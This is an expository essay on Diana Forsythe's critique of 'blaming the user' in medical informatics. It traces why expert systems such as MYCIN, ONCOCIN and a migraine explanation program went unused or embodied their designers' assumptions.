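# Diana Forsythe's critique of "blaming the user" in medical informatics

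## Why medical expert systems went unused

Medical informatics is the field that designs and studies computer systems for medical information and decisions. From the 1970s onward, its researchers built programs that could advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment, some of them very well, but doctors mostly did not use them. Researchers called this the problem of user acceptance. In 1992 the American anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who had spent several years observing the programs' developers, published an essay titled "Blaming the User in Medical Informatics". She argued that the developers blamed doctors for a failure that began in the design of the programs.

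These programs were mostly expert systems, which Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) defined in *Expert Systems* as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to solving problems. A builder questions a specialist, or sometimes several, and puts what they know into a form that a program can use, often as rules such as "if these findings hold, then draw this conclusion." Builders call this stage knowledge acquisition.

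### MYCIN

The standard example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise on serious bacterial infections. A doctor treating such an infection often has to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism. Specialists in infectious disease supplied the program's rules. One was roughly: if the organism stains gram-positive, is round, and grows in chains, then there is fairly good evidence that it is a streptococcus. Other parts of the program selected drugs and doses based on the likely organisms.

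MYCIN worked backward from its goal, a treatment recommendation. It looked for rules whose conclusions bore on that goal, then checked whether the conditions of those rules held, which could mean searching for further rules or asking the doctor a question. The input for a stored case from May 1977 described a feverish 33-year-old woman with an ear infection, impaired kidneys and five hours of neurological signs. It also included her weight, her cell counts, a culture of her spinal fluid and the erythromycin she had started 30 hours earlier. The program used such information to produce advice on treatment. The doctor could also ask why it needed a particular fact, or how it had reached a conclusion, and get an answer in English.

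Doctors never used MYCIN routinely on patients. Its builders explained why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter they wrote about five years after active work on the program had stopped. Few of their reasons had much to do with artificial intelligence. Two of the specialists were leaving Stanford just as the rules needed extending to other infections, and money for the extension was hard to find. The group had also lost its enthusiasm for clinical trials after finding flaws in the program that it preferred to tackle afresh. The builders thought they could have coped with these problems, but they stopped because they were convinced that doctors would find the program unacceptable, "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

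The worst problem was the time it took to use MYCIN. A doctor who was thinking of giving an antibiotic had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored in other Stanford computers. The builders considered linking the machines but dropped the idea for lack of resources. MYCIN ran on a shared research computer, and when that computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. A doctor who knew the crucial fact about a patient could not skip ahead to enter it and had to wait for the relevant question. The builders chose this design so that the program would not have to interpret free English, because they expected its mistakes there to annoy doctors.

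Their remaining reason, unlike the others, places part of the difficulty with the doctors, if only mildly. They wrote that data on antibiotic prescribing showed a need for a program like MYCIN, but that individual doctors did not recognize this need, since most seemed content with the way they already chose antibiotics. This is also a prediction. Nobody installed MYCIN on a ward and observed whether doctors rejected it, so its history alone cannot show what they would have done with it.

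### What ONCOCIN changed

The group tried to avoid these obstacles in its next system, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans, known as protocols. The choice of subject was part of this effort, because protocol documents already set out much of the knowledge the program needed, and the doctors who followed them already filled in a paper form, the flow sheet, at each visit. Design began in July 1979, and one of the team's first tasks was to study how information moved through the Stanford oncology clinic. Programmers showed mock-ups to people with little experience of computers, revised the designs in response to their comments, and showed them again.

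ONCOCIN went into limited use in the clinic in May 1981. Its screen imitated the flow sheet that doctors would otherwise have completed by hand, so the five to seven minutes a doctor spent at the terminal replaced existing paperwork. Doctors could enter items in any order and leave any blank except the white cell count, the platelet count and recent radiation therapy. One part of the program collected the data while another worked out the treatment, and the recommendation was generally ready by the time the doctor had finished typing. The keypad had its digits in the order of a push-button telephone and a key marked "Next Blank", because the usual "Next Field" was computer jargon.

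Even so, the builders guessed wrong in places. The first version interrupted data entry whenever it needed an unusual fact, which irritated the doctors. It also required them to justify small departures from the recommended dose, including those made by choosing a pill size that suited the patient better. The team moved the extra questions later in the sheet and made them optional. It also asked its own oncologists for a range within which a dose change did not matter. Some users then asked whether the program could write the progress note for the visit. Once it could, doctors no longer had to dictate one, and the builders report that the system immediately became more attractive.

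It is harder to say how far ONCOCIN succeeded. At the time of the chapter, it covered only some patients and protocols, and its builders admitted that it was still an exception to the daily routine. It also relied on a data manager who trained the doctors and was on hand whenever the system was running. ONCOCIN differed from MYCIN in its medical task, its interface and the part practicing doctors played in its design, so comparing the two cannot show which change mattered. But its builders concluded that design has to start from users' needs and constraints, and that people will tend to resist a program that takes extra time. Well before Forsythe's essay, leading figures in the field had said in print that good medical advice could go unused because of the way a system delivered it.

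### Asking the doctors

Another explanation, less flattering to doctors, was that they avoided computers because they felt threatened by them. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) begin *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* by citing both views. Friedman and Gustafson had suggested in 1977 that designers tended to build systems that were neither convenient for physicians nor responsive to their needs, while Schwartz had written in 1970 that physicians saw formal decision aids as a threat to their jobs and professional stature. Teach and Shortliffe complained that such opinions generally rested on personal experience, so they asked physicians, as potential users, what they thought. Edward Shortliffe had built such a system himself, MYCIN.

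The questionnaire went to two groups. The first was people registered for a two-day tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980; 85 physicians, 90% of those registered, replied before the course. The second was a random sample of 149 doctors from Stanford's clinical faculty and its affiliates in the surrounding community, of whom 61 (41%) replied. The 146 respondents answered questions about which of eight real or imagined applications they would accept, what effects they expected advice-giving programs to have on medicine, and what they thought such programs should be able to do.

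On average they accepted 5.5 of the eight applications. They took more readily to programs that helped doctors than to programs that took over something doctors did themselves. Surgeons accepted fewer (4.35) than doctors in fields such as internal medicine and pediatrics (6.03). On what programs should be able to do, the researchers scored the answers from -2 to +2, with a positive score meaning that respondents thought the ability important. These are some of the averages:

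| A consultation program should... | Mean score |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

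So the doctors wanted a machine that could give its reasons, as a colleague would, and did not require it to be infallible. But MYCIN could already give its reasons, and its builders still expected doctors to reject it. The doctors' strong wish for access at any time and place fits the builders' diagnosis. The modest score they gave to low effort fits it less well, though people may not rank convenience highly until they have to use a slow terminal.

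The evidence on fear comes from the questions about expected effects, where a positive score means that respondents thought the effect *unlikely*. On average, they doubted that consultation programs would threaten a physician's self-image (0.32) or lower the physician in patients' eyes (0.45), and they doubted even more that the programs would reduce the need for specialists (0.99). Their average ratings made only three of the 17 effects likely, all by small margins: more government control of medical practice, higher costs, and patients blaming the program for mistakes. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that the results did not support the explanation based on fears about job security and prestige. But respondents disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation on the self-image question was 1.23 on a scale only four points wide, so a fair number of them must have seen a threat.

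The tutorial was also a test of whether education would make doctors more receptive. Half of the participants completed the questionnaire again afterward. They reported knowing much more about computing, but the number of applications they accepted rose only from 5.8 to 6.0, which was not statistically significant. That number had started high, which left limited room for a rise. The course did raise their average score for demands, from 0.44 to 0.72.

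These results call for caution because more than half of the respondents had chosen to attend a course on medical computing, and most of the comparison sample never replied. Doctors in private practice, the intended users of many of these systems, had less favorable expectations than academics (0.22 against 0.55). Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to the country's physicians. Their recommendations are less cautious, seeing no reason to think that a national survey would come out very differently, but the footnote is the safer guide. Besides, it is easier to approve of an imagined program on a questionnaire than to spend time using a real one while a patient waits. The survey is evidence against the idea that doctors were hostile on principle, but it doesn't show what they would have used. Reluctance in practice lasted, and *Reasons For Physicians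 Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review from 2018, still lists disrupted workflow and doubts about the systems' validity among users' complaints.

### Forsythe among the builders

Teach and Shortliffe had surveyed the users, but Forsythe studied the people who wrote the programs. She used ethnography, which combines long observation of people in their own setting with interviews and close attention to what they take for granted. Ethnographers watch as well as ask because people's accounts of their work often differ from what they do. In a software laboratory, an ethnographer might sit in on meetings, or watch a builder question a specialist and notice what neither of them thinks to mention. A questionnaire is poorly suited to finding such omissions, since respondents can only rate the statements that its writer thought to include.

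Forsythe came to computing from more traditional anthropology. According to Western Friend's *Diana Forsythe*, she earned a first degree in anthropology and sociology at Swarthmore College in 1969 and a doctorate at Cornell University in 1974, then did research on migration in the Orkney Islands and on German identity. She went to Stanford as a visiting scholar in 1986 and held a postdoctoral fellowship in the computer science department's Knowledge Systems Laboratory in 1987–88. There she worked in the group of Bruce Buchanan, who had helped lead the MYCIN project, so some of the builders she observed were continuing that work directly. When Buchanan's laboratory moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1988, she moved with it and held research posts in computer science and anthropology there until 1994. She later held positions at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco,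 where she continued to work on medical software and on what information people in medicine need.

Forsythe was a colleague of the people she wrote about. She both observed and worked on projects, including a system that explained migraine to patients. This gave her years of access and practical knowledge of how systems are designed, but also a stake in some of the designs. It also means that much of her evidence consists of field observations that outsiders cannot easily check.

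"Blaming the User" first appeared in 1992 in *Knowledge and Society*, an annual devoted to social studies of science. A year later, Forsythe published a companion article on how builders of expert systems understood their own work, based on the same kind of extended field research. She died in 1997. According to AcaWiki, colleagues led by the anthropologist David Hess then collected her published and unpublished papers. Stanford University Press published the collection in 2001 as *Studying Those Who Study Us*. "Blaming the User" is the first of its twelve chapters. The fourth, Fleck's *Knowing Engineers?*, responds to her work, and her reply follows it.

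## How builders' assumptions led them to blame users

Forsythe's explanation begins with the people who wrote the programs and gets to the doctors last. Laid out in order, the argument of "Blaming the User" runs like this:

1. Builders of medical systems hold general beliefs about what knowledge is, how clinical work goes and what users are like.
2. They do not routinely visit workplaces or talk to users, and they discount local, informal information as unscientific.
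3. Their beliefs therefore go into the design untested.
4. The usual ways of evaluating a system do not expose the beliefs.
5. When doctors leave the system alone, builders put this down to the doctors, and the beliefs survive into the next design.

Forsythe makes most of this argument in two sentences. *A scoping review of qualitative research in JAMIA* (Hussain, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021), which covers a leading journal of the field, uses them as its epigraph. She writes that designers who stay away from work sites are unlikely to meet information that would "cast doubt on the generalized beliefs about work and users" behind their systems. They also exclude, as unscientific, the local information that could help them suit a system to real people in a particular workplace. She is not surprised that users do not want the result.

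Builders lack contact with users, and they also dismiss the kind of knowledge that contact would give them. The dismissal is probably harder to correct, because a builder could spend a month on a ward and still write off everything learned there as anecdote.

### What builders took knowledge to be

The argument depends on a distinction between formal and informal knowledge. Formal knowledge is general, the kind found in textbooks. MYCIN's rule for recognizing streptococci, for example, holds in any hospital. Informal knowledge comes from experience of a place, a job or one's own body. At Stanford, it included knowledge of the everyday obstacles to using MYCIN. Hussain and colleagues read Forsythe as saying that user acceptance was low because the field treated formal knowledge as the only valid basis for a system.

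Her evidence that builders thought this way comes largely from two 1993 articles, the first of which was "Engineering Knowledge". Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, summarize the view she found implicit in the developers' practice, that knowledge consists of rules that apply in any context. She saw a sign of this view in the common habit of consulting only one specialist, or very few. The habit makes sense if the view is true, since a second expert would mostly add expense. But social scientists tend to think that knowledge belongs partly to the group and the setting in which people use it, in which case one expert can supply only some of it. The habit is not conclusive evidence of the view, though, because specialists' time is expensive and a builder who did not hold the view might still have consulted only one.

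Some builders described their work in terms that fit Forsythe's account. They spoke of mining jewels of knowledge out of experts' heads. Some later admitted they had known that physicians knew more than the programs contained, but had assumed the rest was just more rules. Other specialists in knowledge acquisition, however, attacked the mining metaphor, arguing that builder and expert construct a model rather than extract a natural resource.

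In the second article, *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe examined what builders counted as work. They used the word very selectively, and they systematically left things out when describing their own working lives. She called these omissions deletions. (To take an invented example, a programmer might report a week of coding and leave out the meetings that settled what to code.) Builders brought the same selectiveness to their study of the experts whose practice the programs were to reproduce, so whatever they overlooked there could not get into the program.

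Forsythe connected these omissions with a familiar failure that builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff". An expert system could do well on problems inside its area and then fail badly on one just outside it, where a human specialist would cope or at least notice the trouble. Builders saw this as a purely technical problem. She suggested that their tacit assumptions also contributed, a fairly modest claim given that any finite set of rules has limits, whatever its builders believe.

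The cliff, where a system breaks down on unfamiliar cases and gives bad advice, is also a different problem from disuse. MYCIN gave good advice and still went unused. Builders' beliefs about knowledge might explain the cliff. To explain why doctors would not want a competent system, Forsythe has to draw on builders' beliefs about work and users, such as the belief that a doctor will sit through a long series of questions. Even this explanation fits MYCIN poorly, because its builders knew about the delays.

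Builders also had to assume what doctors wanted to know, and in 1992 Forsythe and several colleagues published a study of physicians' information needs. Later research suggests how such an assumption could go wrong. Maggio, ten Cate and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing physicians’ information needs at the point of care*, interviewed 13 physicians at Stanford and nine in Utrecht about their needs and their use of two reference tools, PubMed and UpToDate. They identified six kinds of need, including refreshing one's memory, confirming something, logistics and teaching. A builder who assumes that doctors consult a tool because they are missing a fact would meet only some of these needs. However, the 22 interviews were about two later tools, so they cannot show what builders assumed in 1992.

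### Why nothing corrected the beliefs

Designers' wrong assumptions do little lasting harm if somebody notices them early. *Applying Human Factors Principles to Mitigate Usability Issues Related to Embedded Assumptions*, a 2014 article, gives an example. Designers might expect users to forget a complicated password, but users might text it to themselves and keep the message on their phones, so the more likely problem is that someone else finds it. A designer thinking only about human memory could miss this. According to the article, such assumptions typically come to light when representative users try to perform a task.

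Clinicians still complain that designers do not know the work. In *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* (2025), one interviewee said that the systems usually come from "people who have never done the work themselves". Another said that the hospital's system focused so heavily on individual patients that it could not produce lists by problem or time frame. That looks very much like a designer's untested idea of how doctors work. But these are users' impressions of designers, and the two groups have a similarly limited view of each other's work.

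Forsythe's charge that builders "routinely" kept away from the clinic allows for exceptions such as the Stanford group, which began designing ONCOCIN with a study of the clinic. In one respect ONCOCIN still supports her, because its builders misjudged what doctors would tolerate and found out only once the system was in use. Studying the clinic had reduced their untested beliefs but not eliminated them.

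Evaluation should expose any mistaken assumptions that remain, but in 1991 Forsythe and Buchanan argued that the clinical-trial model of evaluation added to the acceptance problem. The design of such a trial suggests how it could. Researchers test an advice program as they would a drug, giving it to some doctors and comparing, say, their prescriptions with those of doctors who go without. If the first group prescribes better, the program passes. But those doctors agreed to take part, under conditions the researchers controlled, so their prescriptions don't show whether doctors would choose to use the program during a busy clinic. The researchers also decide in advance what to measure, and if they share the builders' beliefs about what matters, they have no reason to measure anything that would challenge those beliefs.

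In *People, Organizational, and Social Issues*, a review of how the field evaluated its systems, Kaplan and Shaw (2002) report similar criticisms from a number of researchers. Experiments may pinpoint what changed but make it hard to tell why, and controlled conditions can exclude the human and cultural factors that affect acceptance in actual use. Kaplan and Shaw prefer longer field studies for those questions. They also describe a publication bias in medical informatics that gives readers little opportunity to learn from disappointing results. So even when an evaluation exposed a bad assumption, people outside the project might not learn about it.

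Kaplan and Shaw's review also contains evidence that the criticism does not apply to every evaluation. Independent researchers evaluated the information system at El Camino Hospital in California extensively during the 1970s. In 1981 outside evaluators published a study of PROMIS, a system for medical records and clinical guidance. They used several methods and examined professional roles, status and user involvement. Methods that could expose builders' beliefs were therefore in print ten years before Forsythe and Buchanan wrote. The criticism does fit the usual practice, since experimental designs still dominated when Kaplan and Shaw surveyed the field.

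### Why she called the problem cultural

The essay's subtitle is "The Cultural Nature of Scientific Practice", where culture means what members of a group take for granted because they learned it from one another. A computer scientist trained to prize general solutions may well see one ward's arrangements as a distraction, and so may the supervisor, the journal's reviewers and the committee that awards the grant, even if none of them is lazy or arrogant. Forsythe also argued that programs, like other tools, embody the values and assumptions of the people who build them, contrary to the common view that technology is free of values.

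On Forsythe's account, even a conscientious builder would leave out the same things, perhaps more thoroughly, so a laboratory could not solve the problem by hiring more careful people. The field would have to change what it teaches and rewards, or involve someone who does not share its assumptions. An anthropologist is an obvious candidate, and Forsythe was one, so she had some stake in this conclusion.

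Calling the beliefs tacit also makes the claim hard to refute, because builders cannot be expected to report beliefs they do not notice, and an observer can dismiss their denials. The claim is stronger where it refers to conduct that someone else could check, such as how many experts a team consulted or how often its members went to the clinic.

### User resistance and its competitors

In 1987 Bonnie Kaplan sorted the barriers that earlier writers had identified into four groups, which Kaplan and Shaw set out again in their review:

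- **Insufficiency:** too little funding or knowledge, or technology that was not advanced enough.
- **The medical environment:** institutions split into separate departments, and medical knowledge that was hard to organize and standardize.
- **Project management:** the difficulty of coordinating clinicians, computer scientists and people from other disciplines.
- **User resistance:** above all, what observers perceived as resistance by physicians.

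Some writers at the time blamed users, but three other kinds of explanation were available, so Forsythe's title does not describe the whole literature.

The list does little to defend the builders, though. They could blame the budget, the hospital or poor coordination rather than doctors and still not question the assumptions in their design. Forsythe's account of how those assumptions survive requires only that builders blame something outside the design. The entry on the medical environment even lists the difficulty of standardizing medical knowledge as an obstacle, whereas Forsythe would have attributed at least part of that difficulty to the wish to standardize it.

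Blaming users points to remedies such as training or persuading doctors, although the course in Teach and Shortliffe's survey had made little difference. A builder who expects training to solve the problem has no reason to ask whether the program suits the work. Kaplan and Shaw suggest treating "resistance" as a response to organizational or social issues that need attention, which would at least get builders to start asking that question.

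### Reasons doctors might have had anyway

Kaplan and Shaw give several reasons why doctors might avoid a system even if its builders understood them well, which would make Forsythe's argument incomplete. Physicians use technologies that seem worth the time and that do not interfere with their workflow, their rapport with patients or their view of themselves as autonomous practitioners. They adopted CT scanning so readily that critics called them overenthusiastic. By 2002, physicians who happily used email were disenchanted with their electronic records. These examples suggest that doctors have no general fear of machines, which supports Forsythe. But we would also expect them if doctors adopt whatever benefits them and builders' beliefs play only a small part.

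The figures from Britain are harder to reconcile with Forsythe's argument. Nearly all general practitioners there used computers, compared with fewer than 10% of hospital physicians. Kaplan and Shaw attribute the difference partly to regulatory and economic incentives and strong leadership. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups did different work and presumably used different software. Still, such a wide gap would be surprising if design assumptions were the main cause, unless developers of general practice software understood their users far better than developers of hospital software did.

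The explanations can overlap, as they do for order entry, in which doctors type their instructions for tests and drugs into a computer. About 32% of American hospitals and 20% of Japanese ones had it, but few physicians used it. One likely reason is that physicians thought such systems benefited other people more than themselves. A builder who had spent a week watching doctors might have noticed who would do the typing and who would benefit. But a redesign could not by itself change why the hospital wanted the data, or pay doctors for the extra time. Legal liability could also discourage use, if doctors didn't want a record of recommendations they had ignored. Fieldwork in a software laboratory is a poor way to learn about these incentives or doctors' concerns about liability.

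Bell, in *Staying Off the Shelf*, a student's response to the essay, accepts most of Forsythe's case but thinks it unrealistic to ask designers to take all the responsibility. Bell wants users to draw up their own requirements and seek designers out. As an example, Bell describes a laboratory that developed a genetic cloning method for other laboratories, which hardly used it. The instructions were confusing, and simpler, cheaper and more effective alternatives existed. The anecdote is second-hand and isn't about medical software, but it does show scientists misjudging fellow scientists. Either the instructions or the alternatives could plausibly explain the failure, and nobody could easily separate the two causes afterward.

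### From a few laboratories to a field

Forsythe's fieldwork covered only a small number of laboratories. Such observation can show that capable people hold a belief and how it gets into their work, but not how common the belief is. Academic laboratories may also be unusual, because a researcher can build a career on a clever program that no hospital installs, while a company has to find customers.

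There is also no comparison with the builders of popular systems. The programs mostly went unused, so their builders' beliefs are bound to look like a cause. If the builders of popular systems held the same beliefs, those beliefs would explain much less. Someone would have to study both kinds of project to find out, and Kaplan and Shaw call comparative studies exceedingly difficult, though important for understanding context.

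A later review by Díaz and Smith offers broader evidence on one of these beliefs, though for a different technology. It covered 112 publications on building machine-learning systems, which learn from data rather than from hand-written rules. Many of the publications left "expert" undefined, and few drew on knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification. Developers tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, for example by having them label data. Díaz and Smith dropped "expert system" from their search terms because the papers it found rarely discussed human expertise. However, they searched only titles, and a published paper may omit conversations that took place. The review suggests that the preference for formal knowledge extends well beyond the laboratories Forsythe visited, but it does not connect that preference with systems going unused.

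Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, another student paper, objects that Forsythe's focus on knowledge engineers was too narrow. Any scheme for representing knowledge in a computer commits whoever uses it to some account of what exists and how to reason about it, and so biases what goes in. On this view, a builder might understand perfectly well that a doctor's knowledge is local and partly unspoken, and still write rules because the program accepts nothing else. This is a serious alternative to Forsythe's explanation, but it applies mainly to the program's contents and doesn't explain why the terminal was put down the hall.

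Fleck disputed Forsythe's account of the engineers in print. She titled her reply "STS (Re)constructs Anthropology" (STS is science and technology studies), so the dispute also concerned what her own discipline was and who could speak for it. AcaWiki's summary of Forsythe's book describes her in this exchange as "an unabashedly critical scholar". Her critical stance does not discredit her fieldwork, but it means she needs more evidence. Time in a laboratory can support a description of what builders believed about doctors, but she also needed evidence from the clinic to show that those beliefs were wrong and that doctors avoided the systems for that reason.

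## The migraine system: assumptions found and assumptions kept

Forsythe's remedy for untested beliefs was fieldwork among a program's future users. She tried it at Pittsburgh, where she ran the fieldwork for the migraine system while also observing its designers. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients*, by Buchanan, Moore and colleagues (1995), is the fullest account of the system and lists Forsythe as the third of six authors. A year later she published a critique of the design under her name alone.

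Migraine suited the project because its treatment depends heavily on conversation. No laboratory test distinguishes it from several other kinds of headache, so a neurologist must rely on the patient's history. About half of patients get too little relief from the first treatment and need to come back. Yet earlier research had found that doctors asked 91% of the 771 questions in 21 recorded consultations. The team wanted patients to get fuller explanations without taking up more of their doctors' time.

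### How the program worked

A visit began with a computer interview. The patient ticked boxes about symptoms, drugs, family history and possible triggers, and clicked on a drawing of a head to show where it hurt. The interview had 104 questions but showed about 50 on average, because many applied only after particular answers. The program printed a summary for the neurologist and stored the answers as a patient model, a structured description that its other parts could use. After the examination, a doctor or nurse entered the diagnosis and the prescriptions.

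Next, a component called the text planner composed an information sheet. It started from a communicative goal, an effect the text should have on the patient, such as making her aware of a drug's side effects. It searched a library of rules for one that could achieve the goal and whose conditions the patient met. That rule usually set smaller goals, and the planner repeated the search until only simple acts remained, such as informing or recommending. Templates turned these acts into English sentences. According to Carenini, Mittal and Moore (1994), in *Generating Patient-Specific Interactive Natural Language Explanations*, the library held about 280 rules, most of which used the patient model. For example, the drug Inderal lowers the maximum heart rate, so athletic and sedentary patients got different explanations of it.

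The patient could click on highlighted phrases and choose further questions from a menu. The program also recorded what information it had already given her. In the builders' worked example, a woman they call Camphor reads on the sheet that migraine often improves after menopause. If she then asks whether she will have migraine all her life, the planner detects that it has already pursued that goal once. It switches to a longer rule, refers back to the earlier remark and adds that attacks often become less frequent with age in both sexes. Camphor was a real patient, but she never used the program. The builders entered her details from a transcript of her consultation.

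### Two assumptions that failed

Forsythe and her fellow fieldworkers spent 70 hours observing consultations at seven neurology-related sites around Pittsburgh. They watched 78 neurology patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and taped 36 of the encounters. They also interviewed 12 migraine sufferers outside the clinic, in case patients had questions they kept from their doctors. They then compiled a list of 166 information needs. Some were questions in the patients' own words, and others were the team's rewording of remarks that showed a patient wanted to know something.

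The team had started with two expectations about patients, which Forsythe discussed in a 1992 conference paper, "Using Ethnography to Build a Working System". The first was that patients would mainly want textbook information on the physiology of migraine and on their drugs. But the fieldworkers found a different order of concerns:

1. Is this something major, such as a stroke or a brain tumor?
2. How does it make sense in terms of what I know about my body and my life?
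3. What will I need to do about it, and how will it affect my everyday life?
4. Why is this happening to me?
5. What is a migraine anyway, and how does my drug work?

The material the designers had expected to put first came last. Patients often kept their most urgent question to themselves, which was whether a migraine could kill them. Several interviewees knew they had survived every previous attack but still feared during a severe one that they might die.

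The team had also expected patients to know relatively little about migraine, so it had planned a conventional tutoring program. But patients had typically learned a great deal about it informally, by living with the condition. They needed help connecting a neurologist's general knowledge with their own circumstances.

Neurologists had agreed with both expectations when the team asked them. This is probably the best evidence in the project for Forsythe's argument, because builders rely on specialists, and here the specialists shared the designers' mistake. More interviews with neurologists might only have made the team more confident. The evidence about what patients wanted instead is weaker, because it comes from a few dozen people in one city. Buchanan and colleagues presented the order of concerns as a hypothesis about migraine sufferers in general.

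The findings led the team to give up the idea of a conventional tutor and build a system meant to help doctors and patients exchange information. Every information sheet discussed tumors and strokes before giving treatment instructions, whether or not the patient had mentioned them. The team put questions that patients had raised into the follow-up menus. They also learned from the tapes which words to avoid. For instance, neurologists sort migraine drugs into prophylactic, abortive and analgesic, but patients generally did not use these terms.

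### "New Bottles, Old Wine"

Even after designers find out what patients ask, they still have to decide whose knowledge to use in the answers. In *Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System* (1995), Forsythe treated these as separate problems, the first of information needs and the second of perspective. She thought designers had made much more progress in getting programs to hold a dialogue than in finding out what people wanted from it. She also concluded that explanations needed to draw on more types of knowledge.

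In her 1996 article "New Bottles, Old Wine", Forsythe argued that the finished migraine system still embodied a physician's point of view, although its designers thought it neutral. By her account, the fieldwork had removed some of the team's assumptions but left the more basic one that information about migraine simply meant the medical account of it.

The builders' own papers give Forsythe's critique a good deal of support. They list the team's medical expert, medical textbooks and literature written for patients as the sources of the program's facts about migraine, but not the people who had migraine. Those people influenced which questions the program answered and the wording and order of its answers, but the answers themselves came mainly from medicine. In this part of the work, the team followed the usual approach to knowledge acquisition, including relying on one specialist.

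Camphor's information sheet omitted some concerns found in the fieldwork. Carenini and colleagues report that patients worried about job discrimination and about avoiding trigger foods and drinks in social situations. The sheet gives detailed instructions for three drugs but mentions neither worry. The team sorted the 166 information needs under seven headings. One was how lifestyle can affect migraine, but none was how migraine affects a person's life, although that was third in the order of concerns. Patients could get more from the program by asking follow-up questions, but everyone saw the sheet first.

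### A rule for believing the doctor

One of the planner's rules shows how a point of view can get into a program without anyone stating it. Its goal is to give the patient evidence for the doctor's diagnosis. The rule applies when the diagnosis is migraine, and it sets the planner four tasks:

1. Inform the patient of the symptoms characteristic of migraine.
2. Cite those that she reported.
3. Remind her of any other symptoms she reported that are associated with migraine, and tell her that they are typical.
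4. Tell her that migraine is often hereditary.

Buchanan and colleagues explain that the resulting passage should "assure the patient that the diagnosis is correct" and relieve worries about more serious conditions.

Apart from anything Forsythe wrote about the system, the rule is one-sided because it collects symptoms that fit migraine but has no step for those that don't. Camphor's history includes a possible fever, which her sheet leaves out. According to the sheet, she reported headaches "similar to yours" in her father, brother and daughter, which it counts as a further sign of migraine. The summary for her doctor records only that these relatives had severe headaches, though it may have abbreviated what she said.

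The program adjusted its description of migraine to each patient. A patient with throbbing pain would read that a severe, throbbing headache is one of the most common symptoms of migraine. For a patient without throbbing pain, the program changed the phrase to "a moderate to severe headache". Both sentences may be true, but a description tailored to each patient will seem to fit her better than a fixed one would, and she has no way of knowing that it was tailored.

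The rule has a reasonable defense. A neurologist had already examined the patient, and a program that cast doubt on the diagnosis based on a questionnaire could terrify someone who already feared a tumor. The fieldwork had shown that patients wanted to know above all whether they had something serious, so the rule served both them and the doctor. But the program took the diagnosis as an input and could not check it, so it would have reinforced a mistaken diagnosis of migraine just as it reinforced a correct one. Its builders knew that mistakes were common, and they quote the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who called the field "strewn with the debris of misdiagnosis and mistreatment".

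Forsythe co-authored the 1995 paper, which contrasts the system with many others because its design "is based on empirical data on actual information needs". This does not contradict her article of the following year, because a program can answer patients' real questions and still answer them as a doctor would. But the 1995 paper also credits the fieldwork with challenging the designers' implicit assumptions as well as their explicit ones, and does not mention that an important one had survived. Grantome, a database of research funding, lists both publications under the same federal grant.

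### What the test users thought

The builders tested the program on 16 people with headaches and symptoms of migraine. Three of them, all women, used it before and after seeing a neurologist, and the other 13 used it without a medical visit. An interviewer sat with each of them and asked a fixed set of questions afterward. These were some of the answers about the explanations:

| Question | Yes | No |
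|---|---|---|
| Did you like using the program? | 16 | 0 |
| Would you recommend it to a friend? | 16 | 0 |
| Did it tell you anything you didn't already know? | 15 | 1 |
| Did you learn anything you would not have asked your doctor? | 12 | 4 |
| Will the information help you manage your headaches better? | 9 | 7 |
| Was anything confusing or inappropriate? | 8 | 8 |

One woman said that the information had "changed my life", and another user read for three hours. Users complained mostly that the program lacked information about the particular drugs they were taking. The program was clearly welcome, at least to people who had volunteered to try it, but it is less certain that it did them any good. Seven of the 16 did not expect it to help them manage their headaches, and the builders acknowledged that they had measured perceptions, not outcomes. They also had no comparison group, so a good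 leaflet or an hour of anyone's attention might have pleased people as much.

The problem Forsythe described would have been hard to detect in this test, because none of the 12 fixed questions about the explanations covered what was missing from them or whether they took the patient's own experience seriously. A person who has had few explanations from doctors may well be grateful for a long account of a doctor's view. The enthusiasm is good evidence that the program met a need, but it is consistent with everything Forsythe said about whose view the program gave.

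### The builders' later account

Four members of the project wrote about the system again in *Designing computer-based frameworks that facilitate doctor–patient collaboration* (Buchanan, Carenini and colleagues, 1998). Forsythe was not a co-author, but they credited her with the fieldwork. By then patients could ask the computer interview to define a term or give the reason for a question. These options mattered because the questions also contained assumptions. Doctors ask about weekend headaches because people tend to sleep later and drink less coffee at weekends. For a shift worker, the question makes sense only if it is about days off.

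The builders were now explicit about perspective. They wrote that the system "must not contradict the physician", since that would undermine patients' confidence in the diagnosis and treatment. It therefore presented the physician's point of view first, and patients could then explore other treatments, or symptoms that might suggest something other than migraine. This position was more open than the one Forsythe attributed to the designers, because others can dispute a stated choice. The builders in effect conceded much of her description while defending the design, but they did not cite her critique. They submitted the paper on 31 December 1996, so they may not have seen her article in time, although they revised the paper the following July.

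The builders also reported that a clinician on the team, after learning how many patients had questions about tumors, began to raise the subject with later patients. This was a small example of informal knowledge reaching medical practice, and the clinician didn't need software to act on it. Their larger claim, that doctors and patients both "benefit greatly" from the system, rests on their own observations of 16 patients, the same number as in the earlier tests. They had implemented only part of the framework and listed problems to solve before anyone could use it routinely.

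### Patients in place of doctors

Like "Blaming the User", the project's 1995 report names designers' tacit assumptions as a possible cause of low user acceptance. But the project dealt with doctors' reluctance largely by choosing different users. The builders reasoned that physicians may resist anything that takes extra time, whereas patients have a clear motive to spend time on their own problems. Someone still had to enter the diagnosis and prescriptions after each visit. The builders were experimenting with ways to do this, and noted that in the meantime a nurse or even a fieldworker could do the typing. The tests therefore do not show whether busy neurologists would have accepted even this small task.

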